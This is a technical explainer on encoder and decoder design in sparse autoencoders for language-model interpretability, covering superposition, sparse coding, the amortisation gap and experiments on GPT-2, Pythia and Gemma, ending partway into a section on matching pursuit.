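# Encoder and decoder design in sparse autoencoders for large language models

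## How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a weighted sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary that may hold thousands or millions. Ideally, each direction corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as legal terms or apostrophes, and the short list of active directions is a readable account of what the model represents at that point in the text. The technique is part of mechanistic interpretability, the effort to work out how neural networks compute their outputs.

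The use of sparse autoencoders on language models dates from the autumn of 2023, when *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) and *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) appeared within weeks of each other. Cunningham and colleagues cite a precedent from 2021, which fitted sparse dictionaries to a language model's layers. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, goes back to sparse sentence embeddings in 2018. By 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI had moved from very small models to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*).

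### Features as directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers, called the activation, for each token. In Pythia-70M, a small open model that Cunningham and colleagues studied, the activation has 512 entries.

Neurons, the individual units inside a network's layers, are often hard to interpret one at a time because a single neuron can respond to unrelated inputs. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Sparse autoencoders are instead based on the hypothesis that a feature, meaning a property of the input that the model represents, corresponds to a direction in activation space, which can involve many neurons.

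In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) state this guess precisely. A representation is linear if every feature $i$ has its own direction $w_i$, and features present together with strengths $a_1, a_2, \dots$ produce the activation $a_1 w_1 + a_2 w_2 + \dots$. In the standard example from word embeddings, the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is near the vector for "queen". Only the step from features to activation has to be linear, so the features may be complicated functions of the text.

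A space with $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but far more that are nearly perpendicular. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks use these nearly perpendicular directions to represent more features than they have dimensions. When two directions overlap, activating one feature also produces a weak signal for the other. This interference does little harm if each feature is rarely active, because overlapping features are then rarely active at the same time.

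Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in a network small enough to inspect completely. They generated artificial features, each of which was zero with a set probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. They then trained the network to recover these features after passing them through a layer with fewer dimensions than features. With five features that were often active and two dimensions, the network stored the two most important features at right angles and dropped the rest. As the features became active less often, it began to store extra ones along overlapping directions. A purely linear version of the network never did this, since it required a nonlinearity at the output, which can filter out small amounts of interference.

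This evidence comes from toy networks, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much carries over to real ones. Bricken and colleagues are agnostic about whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) add in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that a faithful, sparse and interpretable decomposition would be useful even if part of the model's computation did not fit the hypothesis.

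### From activation to sparse code and back

Suppose an activation $x$ has $d$ entries and the dictionary has $m$ atoms, with $m$ larger than $d$. In the form that Bricken and colleagues used, the autoencoder computes

$$s = W(x-b)+c, \qquad z = \mathrm{ReLU}(s), \qquad \hat{x} = Dz+b.$$

The encoder matrix $W$ has one row per latent. Multiplying it by the activation gives each latent a score, which the offset $c$ shifts up or down. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and what remains is the sparse code $z$. The decoder $D$ has one column per latent, its atom, and the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is the sum of the atoms weighted by $z$. The vector $b$ is a constant that the encoder subtracts and the decoder adds back. Training adjusts all of these by gradient descent to minimise, on average over a large set of activations,

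$$\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2+\lambda\|z\|_1.$$

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The right-hand term is a constant $\lambda$ times the sum of the latent values, and it pushes most of them to zero.

A designer can therefore separately vary how the scores are computed, how the few active latents are selected, and which atoms the dictionary contains. Here, ReLU and the penalty jointly select the latents, while later designs use gates, thresholds or fixed budgets. Lamsiyah and colleagues' general formulation allows any encoding function and any penalty but keeps the decoder linear.

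Small numbers make the mechanism easier to see. Take a two-dimensional activation space and three atoms of length one:

$$d_1=(1,\,0), \quad d_2=(0.6,\,0.8), \quad d_3=(0,\,1).$$

Let the activation be $x = 1\cdot d_1+2\cdot d_2=(2.2,\,1.6)$, so the code we want to recover is $(1, 2, 0)$. If $b$ is zero and the rows of the encoder are the atoms themselves, the products are 2.2, 2.6 and 1.6. Feature 3 is absent, but its latent still gets a score of 1.6 because $d_3$ overlaps with $d_2$, an effect called interference.

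With an offset of −1.6 on every latent, the code is $(0.6,\,1.0,\,0)$. The correct latents are active, but their values are too small, and the reconstruction $(1.2,\,0.8)$ has a squared error of 1.64. With a milder offset of −1.0, the code is $(1.2,\,1.6,\,0.6)$. Latent 3 is now active when it should not be, but the squared error falls to 0.08, about a twentieth of its previous value. A low reconstruction error therefore does not by itself show that an autoencoder has found the right features.

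### The older problem of sparse coding

Recovering a code like $(1,2,0)$ when the dictionary is known is a problem much older than language models. *Sparse coding* is its name, and it began in the 1990s, as *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) recounts, as an attempt to reproduce the response patterns of neurons in the visual cortex of mammals. Given $x$ and $D$, the task is to find

$$\min_z\; \|x-Dz\|_2^2+\lambda\|z\|_1.$$

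Ideally, the penalty would count the active latents, but finding the sparsest code is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every instance in reasonable time. Penalising the sum of the latents' absolute values instead makes the problem convex, so any local minimum is also a global one. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) adds that efficient methods recover the code when the atoms are close to orthogonal.

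The classic solver is ISTA, the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm. It repeats one update:

$$z_{t+1}=S_{\eta\lambda}\big(z_t-2\eta D^\top(Dz_t-x)\big).$$

The expression in brackets is an ordinary gradient step of size $\eta$. It subtracts the current reconstruction $Dz_t$ from the activation and raises the latents whose atoms point along the difference. The function $S_{\eta\lambda}$ then moves every entry towards zero by $\eta\lambda$, setting it to zero if it would cross. If codes can't be negative, this is the same as subtracting $\eta\lambda$ and applying a ReLU.

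In the three-atom example, ISTA starts from zero with $\eta=1/4$ and $\lambda=0.4$. The first step gives $(1.0,\,1.2,\,0.7)$, with all three latents active, and the second gives $(1.14,\,1.22,\,0.57)$. Latent 3 then declines by about 0.016 a step and reaches zero only at step 31, after which the code settles at $(0.875,\,1.875,\,0)$. The support is now correct, but the penalty makes each active magnitude 0.125 too small. Doubling $\lambda$ removes latent 3 after roughly 13 steps but doubles this shortfall.

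This slowness is well known. Beck and Teboulle (2009), in *A Fast Iterative Shrinkage-Thresholding Algorithm for Linear Inverse Problems*, introduced the accelerated version, FISTA. It performs the same gradient step and threshold, but starts each one from a point beyond the latest estimate, further along the line from the estimate before:

$$y_t=z_t+\beta_t\,(z_t-z_{t-1}),$$

where the weight $\beta_t$ follows a fixed schedule that *FISTA-Net* (2020) writes out in full. After $k$ steps the guaranteed distance from the best objective value shrinks like $1/k^2$, against $1/k$ for ISTA, at practically the same cost per step. The advantage does not last all the way. Tao, Boley and Zhang (2015), in *Local Linear Convergence of ISTA and FISTA on the LASSO Problem*, proved that close to the solution FISTA becomes the slower of the two, and they suggest switching back to ISTA for the end of the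 run.

The link to sparse autoencoders appears when ISTA starts from $z_0=0$ and stops after a single step. There is no earlier reconstruction to correct, so the update reduces to

$$z_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(2\eta D^\top x-\eta\lambda).$$

*Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models* (2024) derives the same expression, up to a constant factor. This expression has the form of a one-pass encoder, with the transposed dictionary as its weights and the same negative offset for every latent. ISTA's next step adds a term that a one-pass encoder lacks, $-2\eta D^\top D z_1$, which lowers each latent according to how much the active atoms already account for. In the example, this term eventually drives latent 3 to zero. Bricken and colleagues describe their encoder as a linear, amortised approximation to stronger sparse coding algorithms, because it applies one learned function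 to every activation instead of solving a new optimisation problem for each. Any accuracy lost this way is called the amortisation gap.

### Learning the dictionary

Sparse coding assumes a known dictionary. For a language model the dictionary is unknown, and learning it is a separate and harder problem. The objective is not convex in $D$ and the codes together, but it is convex in either one when the other is fixed. The textbook's method therefore alternates between them, running some ISTA steps on the codes with the atoms fixed, then taking a gradient step on the atoms with the codes fixed, and repeating. Theorists have proved that schemes of this kind converge to the correct dictionary, at least when they start near it.

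A sparse autoencoder updates its encoder and decoder together instead of alternating between computing codes and updating the dictionary. The decoder therefore learns a dictionary that works with the codes the encoder can produce, and either part can cause a poor result. After training, one can still separate the two by keeping the dictionary and recomputing the codes with ISTA.

Either way, training needs a constraint on the length of the atoms. Halving every latent value and doubling every atom leaves the reconstruction unchanged but halves the penalty. Repeating this drives the penalty towards zero without making the code any sparser, and the atoms grow without limit. The textbook prevents this by capping each atom's length at one. Bricken and colleagues and Rajamanoharan and colleagues fix the length at exactly one, and Cunningham and colleagues also normalise their atoms. Fixed lengths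 also make magnitudes comparable, since a value of 2 then means the same distance in activation space for every latent. Lamsiyah and colleagues advise recording the normalisation for that reason.

### Measuring reconstruction and sparsity

*L0* is the average number of latents active per token. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) give a typical range of 20 to 200 in *SAEBench*, a benchmark suite for sparse autoencoders. Their widest dictionaries have about 65,000 latents, so an L0 of 100 means that about one latent in 650 is active on average.

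Raw squared error depends on the scale of the activations, which makes it hard to compare across models, so researchers normalise it. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) divides it by the error from always predicting the mean activation. A perfect reconstruction then scores 0, and predicting the mean scores 1. One minus this score is the explained variance. Some papers divide by the average squared length of the activations instead, which can give a much smaller number. If activations have a variance of 1 around a mean vector of squared length 9, their average squared length is 10, so an average squared error of 0.2 is 20 per cent of the variance but only 2 per cent of the average squared length.

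Another measure, loss recovered, is based on how well the language model predicts the next token when the reconstruction replaces the real activation. It ranges from 0 per cent, for an activation of all zeros, to 100 per cent, for the original. Its weakness is that even a mediocre reconstruction scores highly, because replacing an activation with zeros makes the predictions so much worse. Gao and colleagues report 98.2 per cent for their largest autoencoder, which has 16 million latents and was trained on GPT-4's activations. They also report that GPT-4 with the reconstruction in place predicts text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its compute.

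L0 and reconstruction error have to be read together, since allowing more active latents makes reconstruction easier. Even together, they can mislead. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide dictionary with an atom for every possible activation could reconstruct each one perfectly using one active latent, but would explain nothing.

A dictionary's width can overstate how many of its latents are in use, because some stop activating during training. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not been active for 10 million tokens, and without countermeasures they saw up to 90 per cent of latents die. They reduced this to 7 per cent in their largest autoencoder by initialising the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss term that trains dead latents to help reconstruct the remaining error. Bricken and colleagues used a longer window of about 100 million activations,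 and periodically reset dead latents to point towards inputs the autoencoder was reconstructing badly.

The number of dead latents depends on how rarely a latent must activate to count as dead. In a replication published alongside *Towards Monosemanticity*, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda found no dead latents, but more than half were active on fewer than one token in 10,000. Nearly all of these rare latents had the same encoder direction but different decoder directions, and a single input activated 95 per cent of them.

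### Tied and separate weights

In the three-atom example, the encoder's rows were the atoms themselves. Such weights are called *tied*. Cunningham and colleagues tied the weights of their autoencoder because they expected the direction that detects a feature to be much the same as the direction that defines it. Tying also halves the memory the autoencoder needs and leaves only one direction per feature to interpret.

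Bricken and colleagues trained the encoder and decoder matrices separately and found that they came to differ systematically. Three of their latents responded to different kinds of base64 text, a way of encoding data as letters and digits. The latents' decoder atoms were similar. Their encoder rows were also similar but pointed further away from one another, which reduced crosstalk between the latents.

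In the running example, replacing the encoder's rows with the tilted rows $(1,\,-0.75)$, $(0,\,1.25)$ and $(-1.33,\,1)$ and setting the offsets to zero gives the activation $(2.2,\,1.6)$ scores of 1, 2 and about −1.33. After the ReLU, the code is exactly $(1,2,0)$, in one pass and with no shrinkage. But if feature 3 alone is present, with $x=(0,1)$, latent 2 gets a score of 1.25 and fires falsely. No choice of rows can prevent all such errors, because the atom $d_2$ lies between the other two, so any row that responds to it must also respond to $d_1$ or $d_3$. An offset can suppress a weak false response, but a strong enough one will still make the latent fire.

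In the replication, Nanda found that the median cosine similarity between a latent's encoder row and its atom was only 0.5, where 1 would mean the same direction, so training does use the extra freedom. There is little evidence from 2023 on whether this improves the features. Bricken and colleagues support their design choices with intuition and anecdote, and say they ran no rigorous ablations. Cunningham and colleagues saw no loss from tying on the residual stream (the running total to which each layer adds its output), but some loss on the activations of MLP layers (the blocks of neurons between attention steps). Since Bricken and colleagues worked on MLP activations and Cunningham and colleagues mainly on the residual stream, both groups may have been right about their own data.

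## The case that the encoder limits quality

In the three-atom example, tilting the encoder's rows gave the right code for one activation but a false response to another, and no choice of rows could remove every such error. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2025) proves a general version of this result. When features outnumber dimensions, an encoder made of one matrix multiplication followed by a ReLU must get some sparse codes wrong, even if the dictionary is perfect and a slower algorithm could recover every code. This theorem is the strongest part of the case against the encoder. Only experiments can show how often these errors occur in a real language model and whether fixing them gives more interpretable features, and their results are much more mixed.

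### The gap as a formula

Take an activation $x$ and a dictionary $D$, and write $L(z)$ for the value of the sparse coding objective, squared error plus penalty, when the code is $z$. Let $z_a$ be the encoder's code, and let $z_o$ be the code that minimises $L$ for this one activation. The amortisation gap is the difference between the two values:

$$\Delta(x)=L(z_a)-L(z_o).$$

Sun, Wang and Hu (2026), in *The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders*, use this definition. The gap is never negative, because no code has a lower objective than $z_o$.

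In the three-atom example with $\lambda=0.4$, ISTA settled at $(0.875,\,1.875,\,0)$, with an objective of 1.15 (0.05 squared error + 1.10 penalty). The one-pass encoder with an offset of −1.0 produced $(1.2,\,1.6,\,0.6)$, with an objective of 0.08 + 1.36 = 1.44, a gap of 0.29 from ISTA. The encoder with the stronger offset of −1.6 had the correct support but a gap of 1.13.

The true code, $(1,2,0)$, has no reconstruction error and a penalty of 1.2, so its gap is 0.05. An encoder that recovered it exactly would therefore still fall short of the optimum, because the penalty rewards codes that are slightly too small. The optimal code is "best" only under certain assumptions. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) explains that it is the most probable code if the noise is Gaussian and the codes follow a particular distribution that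 favours sparsity.

O'Neill and colleagues use a different standard in their theorem, where an encoder has a gap if it misses even one of the true codes.

### The theorem and its proof

The theorem concerns $m$ features in $d < m$ dimensions. At most $K \ge 2$ features are active at once, in any combination and at any strengths. The dictionary $D$ must satisfy the restricted isometry property, which means that multiplying a sufficiently sparse code by $D$ roughly preserves its length. Random dictionaries usually have this property when $d$ is larger than about $K\log(m/K)$. Under these conditions, different sparse codes give different activations, so the true code is recoverable in principle, but no encoder of the form $\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx)$ recovers every code.

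The proof needs only codes with one or two active features. Let $A=WD$ be the $m \times m$ matrix whose entry $A_{ij}$ is the score of latent $i$ when only feature $j$ is present, at strength 1.

1. When feature $i$ alone is present, latent $i$ must have the value 1, so $A_{ii}=1$. Every other latent must be zero after the ReLU, so the other entries in that column must be zero or negative.
2. When features $i$ and $j$ are both present at strength 1, the score of latent $i$ is $A_{ii}+A_{ij}=1+A_{ij}$. The correct value is still 1, so $A_{ij}=0$.
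3. The same holds for every pair, so $A$ has ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. Such a matrix has rank $m$.
4. But $D$ compresses everything into $d$ dimensions before $W$ acts, so $A$ cannot have a rank above $d$. Since $d$ is smaller than $m$, this is a contradiction.

The second step explains why the theorem requires at least two active features. With one feature present, an encoder can give the wrong latents negative scores, which the ReLU sets to zero. With two present, the same negative numbers reduce the scores of latents that should be active, and the ReLU doesn't correct that.

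Adding an offset does not help, because latent $i$ must still have the same score with and without feature $j$. $A_{ij}$ is therefore zero again, and the diagonal entries still cannot be zero. TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the highest scores, does not help either if the surviving scores become the latent values. It may select the right latents, but when $i$ and $j$ both survive, the second step still applies to their magnitudes.

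### Five atoms in four dimensions

A small dictionary makes the contradiction concrete. In four dimensions, take the axes $e_1$ to $e_4$ as atoms and add a fifth,

$$d_5=(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12).$$

All five atoms have length one. Any four of them are linearly independent, so no activation has two different codes with at most two active atoms each.

Consider latent 5 on three activations. On $d_5$ its score must be 1. On $e_1+e_2$ and on $e_3+e_4$ atom 5 is absent, so its score must be at most 0. But

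$$(e_1+e_2)+(e_3+e_4)=2\,d_5,$$

so the scores on the two pairs must add up to twice the score on $d_5$, which is 2. Two numbers that are each at most 0 cannot do that. With an offset the sum works out the same way, since the offset appears twice on both sides.

The encoder gets the support wrong here as well as the magnitudes. Because $d_5$ is the midpoint of the two pairs, its score is the average of theirs, so at least one pair scores at least as high as $d_5$. Any threshold low enough to activate latent 5 on $d_5$ also activates it on that pair. The four axes can be split into two pairs in three ways, so latent 5 activates falsely on at least three of the six possible pairs.

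Sparse coding finds the correct support for all three activations. For a small penalty $\lambda$, it gives $d_5$ the code $(0,0,0,0,1-\lambda/2)$ and $e_1+e_2$ the code $(1-\lambda/2,\,1-\lambda/2,\,0,0,0)$, and the result for $e_3+e_4$ is analogous. The only remaining error is the usual shrinkage.

TopK selects the right latents in more cases than a threshold does, but it can still fail. Suppose the encoder rows for latents 1 to 4 are the coordinate axes, the row for latent 5 is $(0.45,0.45,0.45,0.45)$, and TopK keeps the two highest scores. On the input $e_1+e_2$, the five scores are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0.9, so TopK correctly selects latents 1 and 2. On $e_1+0.2e_2$, the scores are 1, 0.2, 0, 0 and 0.54, so it selects latent 5 instead of latent 2.

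### Why guarantees for typical data can still hold

The theorem requires the encoder to be exactly right on every allowed code. An encoder that is wrong on one activation in a million does not meet this requirement, even though so few errors would not matter in practice.

With the same five atoms, how accurate an encoder is depends heavily on the data. Suppose each encoder row is twice its atom and every latent has an offset of −1. If each activation contains one feature at strength 1, the matching latent scores 2 − 1 = 1. The inner product of any two different atoms is at most ½, so every other latent scores at most 0, and the code is exactly right. If 1 per cent of activations contain a pair of features instead, the encoder is still right for at least 99 per cent of activations.

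O'Neill and colleagues discuss earlier theorems, from 2018 and 2019, in which a ReLU autoencoder recovers the support with high probability. The proofs assume that the codes come from a particular random distribution, and often that the encoder's weights start close to the true dictionary. They guarantee recovery only for most codes, so the encoder could still be certain to fail on some.

In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) find that results in the theory of superposition that seem to conflict often assume different readout methods, feature distributions or permitted errors. Their simplest case has two features in one dimension. If the features point in opposite directions, one ReLU can read the positive side and another the negative side, and they fail only when both features are active. As the features become rarer, the share of variance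 that the ReLUs miss shrinks towards zero, while any purely linear readout misses at least half.

Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, prove a limit on the encoder that applies even when the distribution is known. In their model, each feature is independently on or off, and the activation is the sum of the active features' atoms plus Gaussian noise. A latent should ideally output the probability that its feature is present, given the activation. If the feature's atom overlaps another atom without being parallel to it, no combination of one encoder row, one offset and one response curve can compute this probability for all activations.

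The encoder can limit quality because of an effect called *explaining away*. Suppose a lawn is wet, and either rain or a sprinkler could have caused it. A wet roof is evidence of rain, which makes the sprinkler a less likely cause, even though the lawn is just as wet as before. Likewise, how strongly an activation points to one feature depends on which other features are present. A fixed encoder row cannot adjust for this because it measures the activation along only one direction. This limitation has been shown for ReLU encoders and those with a fixed threshold per latent, but the result does not cover TopK, where each latent's activity depends on all the other scores.

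This answers one objection to the theorem, because the failure no longer depends on adversarially chosen codes. But the result still concerns exactness, and an encoder could come very close to the exact probability, so the size of the loss has to be measured.

### Tests with known features

O'Neill and colleagues first measured the encoder's effect on synthetic data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, exactly 3 of them active at a time. They compared the standard one-pass encoder with sparse coding and with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which places a hidden layer between the activation and the latents. For a fourth method, they trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder, discarded its encoder, and solved for each code using the learned dictionary. They scored each method by mean correlation coefficient (MCC), the average correlation between learned features and the true features matched to them,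 where 1 is perfect recovery.

The strengths of the active features were drawn from a standard normal distribution, so about half are negative, but a ReLU latent cannot be negative. If the encoders ended in a ReLU, as in the theorem, even a perfect encoder would reach an MCC of only about 0.73 on these codes. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing methods than for judging how close any method came to perfection.

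In the first test, the researchers trained the encoders directly to predict the true codes, which were known. They used no dictionary, so any difference came from the encoder. The widest MLP, with 1,024 hidden units, scored about 0.1 higher than the standard encoder. The difference was slightly larger with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions and 20 active at a time. That setup is closer to real use but still far smaller than a language model's dictionary.

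The second test fixed the true dictionary and trained the encoders to reconstruct the data with it. The MLPs scored nearly 10 per cent higher than the standard encoder, and solving for each code separately did best. This directly supports the theorem, because the standard encoder left recoverable information unused even with the correct dictionary.

In the third test, the methods had to learn both the codes and the dictionary, as they would on a language model. Sparse coding recovered the codes more than 10 per cent better than the other methods, though part of that lead could come from negative values if its solver was free to use them. Sparse coding and the MLP both recovered the dictionary about 10 per cent better than the standard autoencoder. Sparse coding beat the standard autoencoder in nearly every combination of feature count, dimension and number of active features tested, and its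 lead was larger where compressed sensing theory predicts that the codes are recoverable. The lead shrank but did not disappear when the researchers made some features much more common and stronger than others, as in natural language.

In the third test, replacing the encoder of a trained sparse autoencoder with a per-sample solver gave about the same MCC as leaving it in place, although the solver had helped when the dictionary was correct. O'Neill and colleagues caution that they used a basic solver and may have underestimated this method. Still, the results suggest that the encoder does much of its harm during training, when its poor codes lead the decoder to learn a poor dictionary. Replacing the encoder afterwards would not fix that dictionary. Vafaii and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which such a replacement also failed to recover the missing features.

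### A deeper encoder on GPT-2

A language model has no list of true features to compare with, so O'Neill and colleagues evaluated dictionaries by reconstruction and interpretability. They trained three dictionaries of 16,896 latents on the 768-dimensional activations from layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, using 406 million tokens of web text. The first used a standard encoder, the second used an MLP encoder with 8,448 hidden units, and the third used the locally competitive algorithm, a per-sample sparse coding method in which active latents suppress others with overlapping atoms. They ran this algorithm for 100 steps on each batch.

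The interpretability score is based on 500 latents picked at random from each dictionary. For each latent, GPT-4o wrote a short explanation based on the ten tokens that activated the latent most strongly and the output tokens that the latent made more or less likely. A second instance of GPT-4o then used the explanation to judge whether the latent was active in new examples. The F1 score combines the share of active examples it found with the share of its positive answers that were right.

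| Encoder | Normalised error | L0 | Dead latents | Median F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, one pass | 0.061 | 35.7 | 11% | about 0.6 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 0.055 | 31.1 | 22% | 0.83 |
| Per-sample, 100 steps | 0.070 | 18.6 | none | about 0.6 |

The per-sample method left almost all latents at tiny non-zero values, so its L0 counts only values above 0.00001.

The MLP encoder reconstructed activations better with fewer active latents, and its latents were much easier to explain. This result counters the common worry that a more powerful encoder would produce unnatural features that people cannot understand. It does not show whether the language model uses those features, because GPT-4o scored only how well a description matched the latent's activity.

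For now, the GPT-2 result supports larger encoders more clearly than it supports closing the amortisation gap. An MLP encoder is still amortised, because one learned function handles every activation. The per-sample method was designed to remove the gap, but its latents scored no better than the standard encoder's. O'Neill and colleagues attribute this to suboptimal training, saying they had not optimised the method for experiments of this size. They also say that the MLP's advantage over the standard encoder still needs an explanation.

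The MLP encoder has about 149 million weights, against 13 million for the standard encoder, and left twice as many latents dead. Dead latents never activate, so they offer no examples to explain, and a random sample of explainable latents leaves out more of the MLP's failures. This probably does not account for the whole difference in scores, because the MLP's scores were tightly clustered around a high median, but the 0.83 score overstates the quality of the dictionary as a whole. The test also used only each latent's strongest activations, where explanations tend to look best, and did not include newer designs such as TopK.

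### Changing the inference and keeping the decoder

Sun and colleagues tested amortisation more directly. They kept the decoders of trained sparse autoencoders and computed the codes in three ways. Fully amortised inference uses the encoder's output unchanged. Semi-amortised inference starts from that output and improves it with a few ISTA steps for each activation. Non-amortised inference solves for the code without the encoder. They adjusted the sparsity penalty so that the methods had similar numbers of active latents.

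Sun and colleagues argue that several faults researchers usually treat separately all result from amortised inference, in which one encoder handles every activation. They argue that such an encoder is less accurate on individual activations because it has to do well on average. The faults include dead latents, feature splitting, where several latents share one concept, and feature absorption, where a general latent fails to activate on some inputs because a more specific one has taken over its role there.

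The website Paper Notes gives figures for Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B in a summary that has the same title as the paper. The figures are second-hand and worth checking against the paper before anyone relies on them. The splitting measure is the improvement in F1 from detecting a concept with two latents instead of one. JumpReLU is a selection rule with a learned threshold for each latent.

| Autoencoder | Inference | Normalised error | Dead latents | Splitting | Absorption |
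|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, TopK | Encoder only | 1.499 | 30.7% | 0.053 | 0.225 |
| Pythia, TopK | Semi-amortised | 0.087 | 2.2% | 0.036 | 0.134 |
| Gemma, JumpReLU | Encoder only | 0.341 | 10.2% | 0.032 | 0.923 |
| Gemma, JumpReLU | Semi-amortised | 0.236 | 8.6% | 0.001 | 0.000 |

Every measure improves with refinement, but the Pythia baseline is not a fair starting point. Its normalised error of 1.499 is worse than ignoring the input and always predicting the mean activation, which would give an error of at most 1 under either normalisation. An autoencoder trained to reduce squared error should not do so badly on data like its training data, so either the training failed or something differed between training and evaluation.

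The decoder seems to be sound, since a few refinement steps bring the error down to 0.087 with the same atoms. A mismatch of scale could produce this pattern. Multiplying every value in a perfect code by 2.22 gives an error of about 1.5 times the average squared length, and ISTA would quickly shrink the values back. Whatever the cause, the improvement on Pythia comes mostly from repairing a faulty encoder output, so it provides little evidence about how much a well-trained encoder loses by working in one pass.

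The Gemma baseline is more believable, and reconstruction and dead latents change only modestly there. Absorption falls from 0.923 to zero, which is the most striking result in the table. This would be strong evidence for the encoder's role if examining the latents confirmed it, but such a complete drop could also come from how the absorption measure responds to a different kind of code.

A fall in dead latents can also be misleading, because a short run of refinement can revive latents by giving them small values on activations where their features are absent. In the three-atom example, ISTA similarly activated the wrong latent on its first step and took 31 steps to switch it off. For an autoencoder with the BatchTopK rule, which applies the fixed budget across a batch of activations, Paper Notes reports no dead latents after only 5 steps, when the normalised error was still 0.477. Fifty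 steps cut the error to 0.046, but absorption barely changed, at 0.121 compared with 0.110.

The average amortisation gap also fell during training without a matching improvement in splitting or absorption. Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that a good average hides poor treatment of individual activations. The result also weakens the case that the gap causes splitting and absorption, because both should then become milder as the gap closes.

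Vafaii and colleagues, who favour iterative inference, describe the paper's results as mixed. Solving from scratch made splitting worse for a TopK autoencoder on Gemma and left a standard autoencoder on Pythia with more dead latents. Extra refinement of BatchTopK codes improved reconstruction but hardly changed how well the latents detected labelled concepts. But semi-amortised and non-amortised codes on Pythia-160M made it easier to pick out a target concept without affecting others, and generally did better when the researchers used latents to alter the model's output.

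The failures may have occurred because each decoder had learned to work with its own encoder. A solver that follows a different objective may not use some of the atoms, so those latents go dead. This would fit the third synthetic test, where a solver also gained little from a dictionary trained without it.

### LocA-SAE, an encoder in groups

Solving a separate optimisation problem for every token takes a lot of compute, so Sun and colleagues propose a compromise called LocA-SAE (Local Amortized SAE). It divides the latents into groups and gives each group its own encoder, while all groups share one decoder.

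The grouping depends on how varied a latent's inputs are. For each latent $j$ in an ordinary trained autoencoder, the method takes the activations that switch it on, scales them to length one and averages them. If the average is $\mu_j$, the angular variance is

$$\mathrm{AVar}_j=1-\|\mu_j\|_2.$$

The measure is 0 if all of a latent's activations point the same way and approaches 1 if they point in widely different directions and cancel out. Sun and colleagues treat a high value as a sign that a latent responds to several unrelated things. This is a rough guide, since a latent for a single concept that occurs in many contexts would also have varied activations. LocA-SAE sorts the latents into eight groups by this measure. Each group keeps a fixed number of its highest scores, such as 6 in the first group and 1 in the last. The group encoders start from the original encoder's weights and are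 trained further.

Paper Notes reports that on Pythia, LocA-SAE had no dead latents, a splitting score of 0.013 and an absorption rate of 0.055, all better than semi-amortised inference. However, its normalised error was 0.427, far above the 0.087 achieved with refinement. Its apparent gain over the untreated autoencoder is again relative to a poor baseline, which had an error of 1.499.

It is also doubtful that LocA-SAE reduces amortisation at all. As described, each group's encoder is a single matrix multiplication that scores that group's latents, so stacking the eight matrices gives one ordinary encoder matrix with one row per latent. The method differs from a standard TopK autoencoder only in its separate budget for each group and its additional training. The budgets force the method to use latents from every group on every activation, which could explain the absence of dead latents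 without any improvement in inference. The theorem's limit on magnitudes applies to the stacked encoder as it does to the original.

LocA-SAE eliminated dead latents on Gemma too, but Vafaii and colleagues report that its latents were worse than the standard sparse autoencoder's at detecting labelled concepts.

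## Encoders with several steps or layers

A one-pass encoder cannot adjust one latent's score for what the other latents already explain. The MLP encoder that O'Neill and colleagues tested on GPT-2 addresses this with a hidden layer. Iterative encoders instead build a partial reconstruction, subtract it from the activation, and score the atoms again against the remainder, called the residual.

Researchers either swap in an iterative encoder after training, which changes the codes but not the dictionary, or train the autoencoder with one, which changes both. These two uses need separate evidence, because in O'Neill and colleagues' synthetic tests, a solver helped when the dictionary was correct but barely helped when the dictionary had been trained with a one-pass encoder.

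### Picking atoms one at a time

Take the five atoms from before, the axes $e_1$ to $e_4$ and $d_5=(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, and the activation

$$x=1.2\,e_1+0.8\,e_2=(1.2,\,0.8,\,0,\,0).$$

An encoder with tied weights gives the atoms scores of 1.2, 0.8, 0, 0 and 1.0. TopK with $k = 2$ keeps latents 1 and 5, although the input does not contain atom 5. The reconstruction is $(1.7,\,0.5,\,0.5,\,0.5)$, with a squared error of 0.84. Refitting the two magnitudes by least squares, to about 0.93 and 0.53, reduces the error to 0.43. Reducing it further would require selecting different latents.

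Matching pursuit, an algorithm from 1993, picks the atoms in sequence. It starts with the residual $r_0=x$ and repeats three operations:

$$j_t=\arg\max_j\, d_j^\top r_{t-1},\qquad a_t=d_{j_t}^\top r_{t-1},\qquad r_t=r_{t-1}-a_t\,d_{j_t}.$$

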